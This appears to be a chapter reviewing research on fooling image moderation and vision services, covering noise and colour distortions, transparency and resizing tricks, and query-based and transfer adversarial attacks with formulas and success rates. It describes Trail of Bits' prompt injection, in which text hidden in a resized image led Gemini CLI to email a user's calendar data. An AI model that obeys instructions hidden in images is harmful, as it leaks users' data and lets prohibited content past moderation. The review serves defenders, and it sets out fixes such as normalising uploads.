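Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, found advertisers exploiting this. They collected about four million images from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site. The images included more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements disguised with noise, texture, blur or the removal of colour. Of these advertisements, 35.6% got past all four detectors they tested, from Google, Baidu, Clarifai and Yahoo.

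The team counted a picture only if it had already evaded at least one of the four detectors. The total leaves out pictures that every detector caught, so the one-third figure doesn't apply to all distorted pornography. The results still show that people were using crude, visible changes outside the laboratory by 2019, and that the changes often worked. Yuan and colleagues also examined the first layer of Yahoo's model, which is public, and found that the distortions had badly degraded its information about edges.

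The advertisers had little reason to hide the damage to a picture as long as it still attracted customers. But they had to leave some of the sexual content fairly clear, and Yuan and colleagues used this to detect the advertisements. Their software cut out each person in a picture and checked that region separately, so noise elsewhere in the image had less effect. The researchers estimated that the software found 85% of such advertisements and that 91% of the pictures it flagged were correctly identified.

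More than 3,500 accounts distributed the advertisements, including 1,676 legitimate accounts that had been hijacked. The threat of losing an account for repeated violations can't do much to deter someone using a hijacked one.

### Weapons and faces in 2021

In *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, Borkar and Chen (2021) made parts of weapon photographs transparent and checked whether image services still recognised the weapon. Azure failed to recognise it in 52% of pictures and Google in 36%. The failure rates were 9% for Sightengine and 2% for PicPurify, which both have detectors built specifically for weapons. Borkar and Chen attribute the difference to this specialisation, though how software fills in transparent areas depends partly on the file format.

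Their numbers are approximate. They report testing 50 pictures on each service, but the reported 9% would be four and a half pictures. They also show two pictures that evaded PicPurify, though the reported 2% would be only one. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because a general labelling service could fail by calling a gun a hat, while a weapon detector could fail only by missing the weapon. Still, the gap between the general and specialised services is large, so a site mainly worried about weapons has some reason to prefer a detector made for them.

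Borkar and Chen also tested the reverse problem, in which software reads text that people overlook. They hid faint text in 40 pictures, and in 90% of them Google's text reader found words that people missed at a glance.

Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, studied accidental image damage rather than attacks. They applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, each at five strengths, to 66,662 photographs from four collections. They then sent more than five million images through face detection from AWS, Azure and Google, at a total cost of about $17,500. They recorded an error whenever a service found a different number of faces than in the clean photo. Clean photos produced errors well under 1% of the time, but for damaged photos the lowest average error rate for any service on any collection was 7%.

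Google's service was more robust to noise than the other two, and Dooley and colleagues think it might filter images before analyzing them. That would be roughly the repair that Hosseini and colleagues proposed in 2017. Google still made more errors overall than Azure on all four collections. Image damage caused more errors for older people and people with darker skin. In the collection that recorded lighting, dimly lit people were about 60% more likely to be affected.

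### A larger test in 2026

Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, also tested moderation, sending about 600,000 queries to services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's moderation service is free and built on GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024. The researchers used two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur and three fixed colour changes. To compare the providers, they took 1,000 pornographic images and, like Li and colleagues, attacked only those that a service had flagged.

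The table shows how many images each service flagged before any change, and what share of those it accepted as safe after the change. For the noise test, the researchers allowed only versions that scored at least 0.6 on a standard measure of how much of a picture's structure survives, where an identical copy scores 1.

| Alecci and colleagues | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before any change, out of 1,000 | 962 | 985 | 912 |
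| Accepted after the most effective colour change | 44% | 6% | 8% |
| Accepted after either of the other colour changes | 2–3% | about 1% | 1–4% |
| Accepted after one kind of noise, within the similarity limit | 46% | 32% | 30% |

These rates are well below the near-total failures of 2017 and 2019, but the services may not have improved that much. Deciding whether a picture is pornographic is a much coarser task than choosing the best of thousands of labels. When Alecci and colleagues removed the similarity limit, the results were also closer to the old ones. One kind of noise eventually got every flagged picture past OpenAI's service, the other got 99.6% past it, and the two kinds of blur got 86% and 89% past it. Some of those pictures may have been too damaged by then for anyone to want to view them.

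Amazon did best in the 2019 cat test, but in this comparison it did worst on noise and on the most effective colour change. Amazon may have replaced its models since 2019, or its moderation detector may be less robust than its labelling service. A good result for one of a provider's products doesn't mean another will do as well. Alecci and colleagues did not test Azure, Alibaba or Baidu, which were included in the 2019 test.

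A customer's own settings would also change these rates. For Google, the researchers treated a picture as safe if no category reached LIKELY. A site that checked every picture rated POSSIBLE by hand, as Google Cloud once suggested, might catch some of the images counted as escapes. For Amazon, they counted any label as a catch, so a picture escaped only if the service returned no labels. A customer who lowered Amazon's default cut-off of 50 might therefore catch some of the escaped pictures, but with more false alarms.

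The researchers ran their wider tests only on OpenAI's service, because it is free. They used sexual, violent and self-harm images from the UnsafeBench collection. After the three colour changes, the service accepted between 16% and 35% of the pictures it had originally flagged, compared with 1% to 8% for the pornographic set. It accepted self-harm images most often and violent ones generally least. Part of the difference between the two sets may be due to borderline pictures in UnsafeBench. The service had flagged only 704 of the 3,010 images it received from that collection, and if many of those were borderline, a small drop in score would have been enough to clear them.

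The same colour changes also worked on 14% to 21% of flagged pictures from Hateful Memes, a collection in which the offence may come from the combination of words and image. Alecci and colleagues take this as evidence that the service is fragile when it has to interpret the two together. But according to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks for hate only in text, and the researchers submitted each meme as an image. The service flagged only 1,337 of the 11,605 memes before any change, presumably for sex, violence or self-harm. The experiment is therefore probably weak evidence of how well the service can recognise a hateful meme, altered or not.

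## Tests of files that people and services see differently

Some image files produce two clean but different pictures, one on the viewer's screen and another inside the service. Unlike a noisy or blurred picture, neither looks damaged. The fault lies in the software that reads the file, so a more accurate neural network would not help, because it would still be labeling the wrong picture. Researchers have caused this mismatch through the routine steps of blending transparent areas and shrinking large images.

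### How transparency hides a picture

Besides a pixel's red, green and blue values, PNG and several other formats can store a fourth number, called alpha, which sets how opaque the pixel is, from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). A browser uses alpha to mix the stored pixel with whatever lies behind the picture:

seen pixel = alpha × stored pixel + (1 − alpha) × background

Many image-recognition programs skip this step. They read the red, green and blue values and discard alpha, so the model receives the stored pixel.

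Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an attacker wants the service to receive a dark grey of 0.1 while people see a light grey of 0.8 on a white page. Solving the formula for alpha gives (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 0.22. The browser then shows 0.22 × 0.1 + 0.78 × 1, which is about 0.8, while a service that drops alpha receives 0.1. The attacker can repeat this calculation for every pixel so that the service receives one picture and people see another.

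In *AlphaDog*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2025, Xia and Chen turned this into an automatic attack. An inexpensive laptop took about 13 milliseconds to make each image, and the attacker did not have to query the service first.

Alpha cannot exceed 1, so on a white page the hidden picture must be at least as dark as the visible one at every point. Xia and Chen kept the hidden picture between 0 and 0.2 and the visible one between 0.2 and 1, partly because some photo viewers use a grey background. The table shows the pixel from the example and a neighbouring pixel that has a stored value of 0.2 and should also appear as 0.8. The background values for the two photo viewers come from Xia and Chen.

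| Where the picture appears | Background | First pixel | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that drops alpha | None | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| White web page | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Preview on a Mac | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Photos on Windows 10 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Black page | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In Preview, the two pixels differ by only about 0.01, so the hidden picture stays hard to see. The whole image looks darker than in a browser, though, and on a black page people would see an almost black rectangle.

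### AlphaDog on 100 systems

Xia and Chen examined 80 open-source models and 20 cloud services, including those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. They found that 98 of the 100 discarded the alpha channel. The two exceptions were Google Cloud Vision, which blended images onto white, and Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, which blended them onto black.

The open-source models usually ignored alpha because of a default setting or a programmer's shortcut. OpenCV, a common library for reading images, leaves out alpha unless the programmer asks for it. The libraries TensorFlow I/O and Pillow can read alpha, but programmers typically kept only the three colour channels.

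The researchers made 6,500 attack images: 2,000 PNG files, 4,000 files in four other formats, and 500 designed for systems that add a background. In one example, Amazon Rekognition identified a grey photo of President Biden as President Obama with 99.9% confidence. In another, ChatGPT read a 20 mph sign as 75 mph.

Xia and Chen report a success rate of 100%, but that figure reflects how services handle files more than how well their models recognize images. Once a service drops alpha, its model receives an ordinary, if dark, picture of the hidden subject, and the attack works whenever the model labels that picture correctly. Models also mislabel ordinary pictures, as Microsoft's service did in Goodman and Wei's cat test, so a perfect score over thousands of images probably shows which picture the models received, not that they labeled every one correctly. When Xia and Chen compared file formats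 on the 20 cloud services, they used a single pair of pictures, a cat and a dog. The PNG version, adapted to how each service treats alpha, fooled all 20. The count of 98 systems that discard alpha is firmer evidence than the success rate.

There is less evidence about human viewers. Twenty people recruited around a US university looked at attack images, and all identified the intended picture and noticed nothing odd. For grey backgrounds, Xia and Chen rely on a calculation. The average squared difference between the intended and displayed pictures was always below 0.08, which they treat as evidence that the attack stays hidden. But a value near 0.08 would mean a typical difference of about 0.28, more than a quarter of the range from black to white. People might well notice that such an image looked too dark, even if they couldn't see the hidden picture.

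The attack also gives limited control over colour, which matters for moderation. Each pixel has one alpha value for all three colour channels, so on a white page alpha can make a stored colour paler but cannot turn it into a different colour. A red pixel can become pink or white, but not green. An attacker who wants full control over both pictures must use grey, though the grey part can sit inside a colour image, as the speed-limit sign did. Someone trying to get a picture past a filter needs people to see the prohibited version, so this method suits black-and-white photographs and printed slogans much better than colour pornography. Xia and Chen name content moderation as a possible target, but their published examples are signs, faces, animals and X-rays.

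### Repairing transparency

The simplest fix is to blend every picture onto a fixed background before classifying it. Google Cloud Vision did this with white, so it classified the picture as a person would see it on a white page. To fool it, an attacker would need people to view the picture on a different background. Xia and Chen did not find this mismatch among the default settings of common apps, but a website with a dark theme could create it. A site can prevent this by publishing the blended copy instead of the original, because the copy has no transparency and looks the same on any page.

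Xia and Chen propose a detector instead. It blends the picture onto backgrounds in 256 shades of grey and compares the distribution of brightness in each result with that of the stored picture. If any pair overlaps by less than 5%, the detector flags the file. It classified 1,000 ordinary PNG files and 1,000 attack images without an error, but it may do worse on logos. If a small logo's transparent surroundings contain black pixels, the stored picture is almost entirely black and the blended one is mostly white, much as in an attack. Blending alone avoids such false alarms because the software doesn't have to decide whether a file is an attack.

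Xia and Chen told Google, Amazon and Microsoft about the problem and say the companies' replies indicated "proactive efforts" to address it. Microsoft made the finding a candidate for a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a security flaw. Castañeda (2024) reported in a university statement that the researchers were working with the three companies to reduce the risk. Neither account mentions a completed fix.

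A customer can check how a service handles transparency with a single query, using a test from Xia and Chen's paper. The customer uploads a fully transparent image whose stored colour is red. If the service returns "red", it has discarded the alpha (transparency) channel. If it returns "white" or "black", it has blended the image onto a background of that colour.

### How shrinking changes a picture

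A common input size for image networks is 224 pixels square. An 800 × 600 photograph has 480,000 pixels and a 224 × 224 copy has about 50,000, so the software must reduce nearly ten pixels to one. (This also discards part of any change made by an attacker who relies on repeated queries.)

The quickest method of shrinking a picture, called nearest neighbour, keeps one original pixel for each new one and ignores the rest. If the software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, it keeps one pixel from each block of 16. Suppose all 16 have a brightness of 0.8 and an attacker changes the one that the software keeps to 0.1. The service then receives a pixel with a brightness of 0.1, but the average of the original block falls only to 0.76, so a person looking from a normal distance sees a slightly darker patch.

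Two other common methods, bilinear and bicubic, calculate a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. Many versions use a fixed number of neighbours, typically 4 for bilinear and 16 for bicubic, however much the picture shrinks. So when the reduction is large, most of the original pixels still have little or no effect on the result.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, worked out how to calculate these changes automatically. In the methods they attacked, each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones, so shrinking a picture *A* amounts to multiplying it by two fixed tables of weights, *L* and *R*:

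shrunken picture = *L* × *A* × *R*

The attacker chooses a visible picture and a hidden one. A program then looks for the smallest change to the visible picture that brings every pixel of its shrunken version close to the matching pixel of the hidden one. Xiao and colleagues allowed a difference of up to 1% of the brightness range in their main tests.

The attacker also needs to know the service's input size and shrinking method, which providers don't publish. Xiao and colleagues found them by trial, considering 600 combinations of 100 sizes, two software libraries and three methods. Each test image contained four small hidden pictures (a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat), each of which would appear under only one combination, so 150 queries covered all 600. At a dollar per thousand images, that would cost 15 cents. They inferred that Azure shrank pictures to 227 pixels square, Baidu to 256,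 and Alibaba and Tencent to 224.

The team then hid the same picture of a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top label for every one. Azure tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. The test shows that the method works with many different visible pictures, but it is weaker evidence of how well the method hides subjects other than that sheep. The team tested labelling services, not moderation detectors, but the attack should also work on any detector that shrinks its input in the same way.

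The method works poorly when the original is not much larger than the network's input, because shrinking it then leaves few pixels unused. Differences in brightness can also expose the hidden picture. For example, a black picture hidden in a white one may leave visible dark dots. If the service crops, blurs or rotates an image before shrinking it, the attacker's pixels may end up in the wrong places or with the wrong values, although an attacker who knows the exact steps can often compensate.

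All four companies replied to the researchers. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent confirmed the problem and said they were fixing it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing possible solutions. The 2019 success rates therefore can't show how these services behave now.

### Instructions that appear after resizing

A hidden image can cause a wrong label, but hidden text can do more when the service uses a multimodal model, because the model may treat words in a picture as instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes images whose text becomes legible only after software shrinks them.

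Trail of Bits started with pictures that had large dark areas. Bicubic shrinking calculates each new pixel from a 4 × 4 group of old ones and gives some of them much more weight than others. The company brightened the heavily weighted pixels around the intended letters and left the letters dark. At full size the area still looked dark, but after shrinking it turned red with black text. To learn which shrinking method a product used, the company sent it test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and looked for the distortions typical of each method.

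In the most serious demonstration, a user gave an ordinary-looking picture to Gemini CLI, a Google tool for running its Gemini model from a command line. The model read text hidden in the picture and used Zapier, a service that connects apps, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. This depended on a setting that let the model use Zapier without asking the user first. Trail of Bits took that setting from the default configuration for the Zapier connection, so a user could have it without choosing it.

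Hidden text also worked in Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the AI product Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's website for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the smaller one, so even a careful user would not have seen the version the model received.

A business that uses a multimodal model to moderate images could face a simpler version of this attack. Text hidden in an image could instruct the model to report that the image complies with the site's policy. The attacker wouldn't need Zapier or any other connected tool, because the model's answer decides whether the image appears. Trail of Bits' demonstrations did not include moderation, so they don't show how often a model would follow the hidden instructions in that setting.

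Instructions hidden in an image can work even if the image isn't resized. *AI 黑魔法（10）* (Vivian, 2026) describes an example from October 2023 in which Riley Goodside wrote instructions in white text on a white image. A model followed them, saying it didn't know what the image contained and mentioning a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora. In July 2026, *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) reported that instructions in an image file could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data.

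Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a product must alter an image, the company recommends showing the user the version the model receives. It considers the strongest defense to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This would have stopped the calendar theft even if nobody had noticed the hidden words. Trail of Bits' account includes no response from Google.

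### Using one copy for the service and the public

A site can prevent many of these mismatches by first converting each upload into a standard file, a step called file normalisation. The site's server opens the upload, blends any transparent areas onto white, reduces the picture to a moderate size and saves the result in a format without transparency, such as JPEG. It sends that copy to the provider and later publishes the same copy.

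If a site converts a picture for the provider but publishes the original, the conversion itself can create a mismatch between the image the provider checks and the one people see. Sites that shrink phone photos to fit Azure's limits may do this without realising it. An attacker who worked out how a site shrinks images could exploit the site's own software, regardless of any fixes the provider had made.

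The site should also shrink pictures with a method that averages every pixel. In the earlier block of 16, averaging gives 0.76, so the attacker's 0.1 has little effect. To bring the average down to 0.1, the attacker would have to darken most of the block, and people would see it. Xiao and colleagues could not produce working attacks on some less common methods, but they warn that this does not prove those methods safe. Trail of Bits also advises against relying on the choice of method alone. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) describe a defence that they say prevents every variant of the scaling attack, and they tested it against attackers who adapted to it.

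The provider may shrink the site's copy again. Only the provider can show a reviewer the exact pixels its model received, and the services' usual responses don't include them. A customer can reduce the difference between the copy it sends and what the model receives by sending a fairly small copy, which leaves few spare pixels for an attacker to use, but small details such as a badge or a line of text may then become unreadable. A site that asks people to check uncertain cases should at least show them the copy it sent. A reviewer who sees only the original of an AlphaDog image may conclude that the software made a silly mistake and approve the picture.

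Normalisation can also fix some accidental mismatches. Alibaba checks only the first frame of an animated GIF, so a harmless first frame could conceal whatever follows. A site can prevent this by publishing only that frame, but it loses the animation. Phones often store a photo sideways with a tag that records how to rotate it, and some software ignores the tag. If the site rotates the picture before saving the new copy, the model and the public will both receive it upright.

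Conversion does not remove faint text that is already part of the picture, and it can create new problems. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a summary of a Black Hat Europe talk, lists dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, among the processing steps that could reveal hidden instructions. A site that uses a multimodal moderator therefore still needs to give the model only the tools it needs and treat any text in an upload as untrusted.

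## Tests of computed perturbations: repeated queries and transfer

The verdict can be wrong even when a site publishes exactly the picture it sent for checking, because an attacker may have computed a perturbation that misleads the model. An attacker without the model's parameters must either estimate the perturbation from the service's answers to repeated queries, or compute it on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers.

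### Estimating which way to change the image

The firework photo in Alibaba's example scored 92.40 out of 100 for `violent_explosion`. An attacker who wants to lower that score could nudge one pixel value up, then down, and compare the two results. This method is impractically slow. Testing every value once in a picture 299 pixels square takes 536,406 queries, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*.

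Their own method changes all the values at once in a random pattern. It uses each pattern twice, once added to the picture and once subtracted from it:

g ≈ (1/2nσ) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)]uᵢ

Here x is the current picture as a list of pixel values, and F(x) is the score the service returns for it. Each uᵢ is a random pattern of the same length as x, with entries drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. σ sets the strength of the patterns, n is the number of patterns, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. Each entry of the estimate g shows roughly how strongly, and in which direction, the score responds to a change in one pixel value.

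Suppose σ is 0.01 and the photo's starting score is 0.924 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the first pattern gives 0.926 and subtracting it gives 0.922. Dividing the difference, 0.004, by 2σ gives the pattern a weight of 0.2. If adding the second pattern gives 0.923 and subtracting it gives 0.925, its weight is −0.1. The average of the two weighted patterns is g = 0.1u₁ − 0.05u₂. Patterns that resemble the true direction get large weights, and over many patterns the irrelevant parts tend to cancel out.

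The attacker then shifts every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that should lower the score, keeping each value within a set distance of the original, and repeats the estimate. Each pattern requires two queries, so a step with 50 patterns uses 100 queries, and a limit of 1,000 queries allows ten steps.

Ten steps don't achieve much, because 50 patterns give a very rough estimate of the true direction. With n patterns and a picture of N values, the correlation between the estimated and true directions is typically about √(n/N). For 50 patterns and 120,000 values, the correlation is about 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match. Each step is only slightly better than a random one, so the attack needs many steps.

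Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduce SimBA, a method that does not estimate the model's gradient. SimBA picks a pattern at random from a fixed set, tries adding it to the image or subtracting it, and keeps the change if it helps the attack. The method takes fewer than 20 lines of code, and Guo and colleagues demonstrated it on Google Cloud Vision, among other systems.

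### Skiers that Google labelled as a dog

Ilyas and colleagues tested their method on a public network, Inception v3, running on their own computers. They chose a wrong label at random for each picture and counted an attack as successful only if the network gave that label, which is harder than getting any wrong label. No pixel value could change by more than 5% of the brightness range.

The table shows how much the attack depended on what the attacker could see. The last two columns convert the number of queries into a cost, at Amazon's current price of $1 per 1,000 images, and a time, at Google's default limit of 1,800 requests a minute.

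| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $12 | 6 minutes |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $50 | 28 minutes |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $2,700 | 25 hours |

An attacker who sees only a label has no score to put into the formula. Ilyas and colleagues computed a substitute score by sending 50 slightly noisy copies of each picture and measuring how consistently the classifier still returned the wanted label. This multiplies the number of queries by 50, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the last two rows.

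Google Cloud Vision returns scores only for the labels it ranks as most likely. When Ilyas and colleagues submitted a photo of skiers, "dog" was not among the labels, so they had no dog score to raise. They therefore started from a photo of a dog. Their program repeatedly moved the picture a little closer to the skiing photo and then adjusted it to raise the dog score again, keeping "dog" on the list throughout. The final picture looked like the skiers, but Google's top label for it was "Dog", at 91%. The skiing labels were gone, although "Snow" remained at 84%.

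The experiment used a single photo and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 10% of the brightness range, twice the limit in the laboratory test. Ilyas and colleagues do not report how many queries it took. The team's short account, labsix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), offered the pictures for download so that readers could try them on Google's demonstration page. The experiment showed that the attack was possible on a commercial service, but it gives little evidence of how often the attack would succeed or how much it would cost.

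A moderation detector may be an easier target than this, because it can return the score that the attacker wants to lower, and any harmless verdict will do. Ilyas and colleagues mention Clarifai's nudity detector, which returned a probability for every picture, but they did not attack it. At its 2018 price, a million queries cost $2,400. Google's SafeSearch answers only in words, so an attacker would need something closer to the expensive label-only method.

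### Encoding, resizing and a budget of 1,000 queries

By the early 2020s, researchers were reporting attack success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries per image. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom, 2025) argues that many such results are too high because the researchers attacked models on their own computers and fed the altered pixel values straight into the network. Cloud customers have to send an image file instead.

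Wu and colleagues ran three well-known attacks on 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet category, with a budget of 1,000 queries per image. They ran each attack on a local model, then through a web service that decoded and resized the files. Square Attack and Bandits succeeded much less often through the web service. Square Attack changes square patches in random places and keeps the changes that help. Bandits estimates the direction much as Ilyas and colleagues do but also reuses what it learned from the previous step. The third attack, SimBA, succeeded only about 5% of the time in either setting.

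Several steps between the attacker and the model cause trouble:

- **Saving the file.** Ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Ilyas and colleagues used a σ of 0.001 in their laboratory test, which typically moves a value by a quarter of one level. Rounding would wipe out about 95% of those changes in the first step, and the paired queries would return almost the same score. An attacker on a live service needs coarser patterns, which make the estimate less exact.
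- **Clipping.** If a pixel value is already 250, the attacker cannot raise it by 13, because the file has no value above 255. A local program may accept 263 without complaint. Wu and colleagues found that the published Bandits code sent such impossible values to the model, which inflated its success rate.
- **Compression.** JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail. A faint perturbation consists largely of fine detail, so some of it disappears.
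- **Resizing.** Changes to pixels that the service discards when it shrinks a picture don't affect the score, so their entries in the estimate are pure noise. An attacker who searches by trial and error also has far more places to try.

SimBA probably did poorly simply because 1,000 queries changed too little of the picture. If each pattern is a single pixel value, they can alter at most 1,000 of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel picture, and none by more than 5%. That rarely changes the classification, with or without resizing.

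Wu and colleagues ran their experiment on their own server, DeepAPI, which hosted three public networks, although they describe it as an attack on cloud services. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of file handling quite well, but doesn't measure how Google's or Amazon's models respond. There is little evidence from live services. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) describes a test on Imagga, a commercial tagging service, in which the attack tried to remove the original top three labels with at most 500 queries per picture. The method first learned from four surrogate models what useful perturbations look like, and it did better than the query attacks it was compared with. But the test used only 20 pictures, so each one accounts for five percentage points in the results.

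An attacker can also get around some of the obstacles that Wu and colleagues identify. Several services accept lossless PNG files, and Xiao and colleagues needed only about 150 queries to work out a service's input size and the method it uses to shrink images. These methods work best through the attacker's own account. A site that converts and shrinks every upload restores the obstacles, because the uploader cannot see or skip those steps.

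### What repeated queries cost

Wu and colleagues put the price of cloud queries at about $1 per 1,000. Their experiment used up to a million queries per attack, which would have cost up to $1,000 on a commercial service. This helps explain why researchers prefer local models, but someone trying to get one picture past a filter could make 1,000 queries for about $1.

Time matters more, because a cloud service typically takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer a query, according to Wu and colleagues, while a local model can answer more than 100 a second. Sending 1,000 queries to the cloud service one after another takes 8 to 33 minutes, and sending a million takes 6 to 23 days. But the 100 queries in one step of the two-sided estimate don't depend on one another, so an attacker can send them together. Ten steps could then take less than a minute if the provider's rate limit allows it. SimBA gains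 less from this, because each change builds on the last. Wu and colleagues released software for parallel attacks on one picture or on many.

Wu and colleagues also chose to limit attacks to 1,000 queries. The median attack in laboratory tests by Ilyas and colleagues took 11 to 50 times as many, even without any file handling. The low success rates in Wu and colleagues' tests are good evidence that cheap, quick attacks usually fail. They are much weaker evidence about an attacker who spends $50 on each picture, though such an attacker sends tens of thousands of nearly identical images, which a provider could notice.

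### Transfer from a surrogate model

A transfer attack needs few queries or none, because the attacker computes the perturbation on a downloaded public model and sends the service only the finished picture. This can work because networks trained on similar photographs rely on similar features, so a change that obscures those features for one network often obscures them for another.

Ilyas and colleagues cite 2017 work by Liu and colleagues, who used a group of public models to make pictures meant to get a particular wrong label from Clarifai. Only 18% did, though getting any wrong label was easier. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (Goodman, 2020) returned to the test with 100 cats, this time with computed perturbations. The surrogate was ResNet-152, a public network, with only its last layer retrained. The attack changed the surrogate's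 label and also pushed the picture's high-level features, such as those that respond to eyes and noses, as far as possible from those of the original. Goodman guessed that commercial services were built on similar public networks and would depend on the same features.

Goodman reports success rates of over 90% against Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai with two queries per picture, although elsewhere the paper gives the figure as "almost 90%". Goodman used the same definition of success as in the earlier cat test, so Microsoft's ordinary mistakes again count as successful attacks. Goodman also accepted any picture with a signal-to-noise ratio above 20 decibels, but at that level the typical error is a tenth of the brightness range, which people can easily see.

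According to Goodman, transfer attacks on moderation were difficult because there were too few public models for recognising pornography or violence to use as surrogates. Newer attacks use CLIP networks instead, and try to make the list of numbers these networks produce for one picture resemble the list for another.

The attacker chooses a source picture, x, which people should see, and a target picture, t, which the model should describe. If f is the surrogate network, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes this as small as possible:

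1 − cos(f(x + δ), f(t))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Since the attacker has the surrogate's parameters, they can use calculus to compute the exact effect of every pixel value instead of estimating it with random patterns. The attacker usually adds up the results over several surrogates so that the perturbation doesn't rely on features peculiar to one.

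### Commercial multimodal models in 2026

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used five surrogates, three of them versions of CLIP. The method matches the pictures as a whole, and it also sorts each picture's patches into ten groups and matches corresponding groups. At every step, it tests the perturbation on brighter, darker and tinted copies. No pixel value could change by more than 16 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 6%.

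In August 2026, researchers sent 1,000 altered pictures to each of five recent models and compared the results with those of two earlier attacks, M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack. Their own attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average.

| Target model | Jia and colleagues | Better of the two earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
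| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

A better attack roughly doubled the success rate against the same GPT-5.6 models, which had seemed fairly robust to earlier attacks. A low success rate in a published test may therefore only mean that nobody has yet tried a good enough method.

File handling matters less for transfer attacks than for repeated queries. In a smaller test, with 100 pairs of pictures and six other commercial models, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%. The attacker doesn't have to detect tiny changes in a score, and a perturbation that works on five surrogates and on tinted copies can usually survive a little compression. However, the same attack on the same six models averaged only 75.0% over the full 1,000 pairs. The ten-point drop from 85.5% is a good reason to distrust results from 100 pairs, particularly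 when the researchers also used samples of that size to tune the method.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 77.1% on ten commercial models with only three surrogates, all versions of CLIP. Existing attacks compare pictures using only the surrogate's final layer, but this one also uses several layers before it. It also randomly switches off parts of the surrogate during the computation, so the perturbation is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one network. Each picture takes about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

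Larger perturbations succeeded much more often. On six of the models, the average success rate was 81.4% when pixel values could change by up to 16 levels, 67.3% at 12 levels and 47.7% at 8. Using a single surrogate could lower the success rate to 60.0%. More reasoning did not reliably protect the models. GPT-5.5 was fooled 64% of the time when it answered directly and 70% when it reasoned at length.

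Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7.

The vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model, may be part of the explanation. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares versions of LLaVA, an open multimodal model, with different encoders. Perturbations transferred well between encoders of the same family but poorly between families, even when the language model was identical. A company could therefore greatly improve its language model without reducing this weakness. Commercial providers mostly don't publish which encoders they use.

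Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, examined why transfer sometimes fails. They compared the 20% of each picture that mattered most to one version of CLIP with the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA. The shared area was 11% of the combined area, about what two random choices would give. A perturbation concentrated on the regions important to the surrogate can therefore miss those important to the target. To address this, they wrote a short caption for each picture and directed more of the perturbation at the objects it named, because any model that describes the picture has to rely on those objects. This method made GPT-5.4 describe 81.7% of the pictures wrongly.

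### How the studies judged success

Three of these studies tested attacks on GPT-5.4 and reported success rates of 67.2%, 77.2% and 81.7%. These rates are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues, who reported the highest, counted an attack as successful if a judging model marked the caption wrong. Jia and colleagues and Nie and colleagues required GPT-5.4 to describe a specific different picture, which is harder, but they allowed larger average changes to the pixels.

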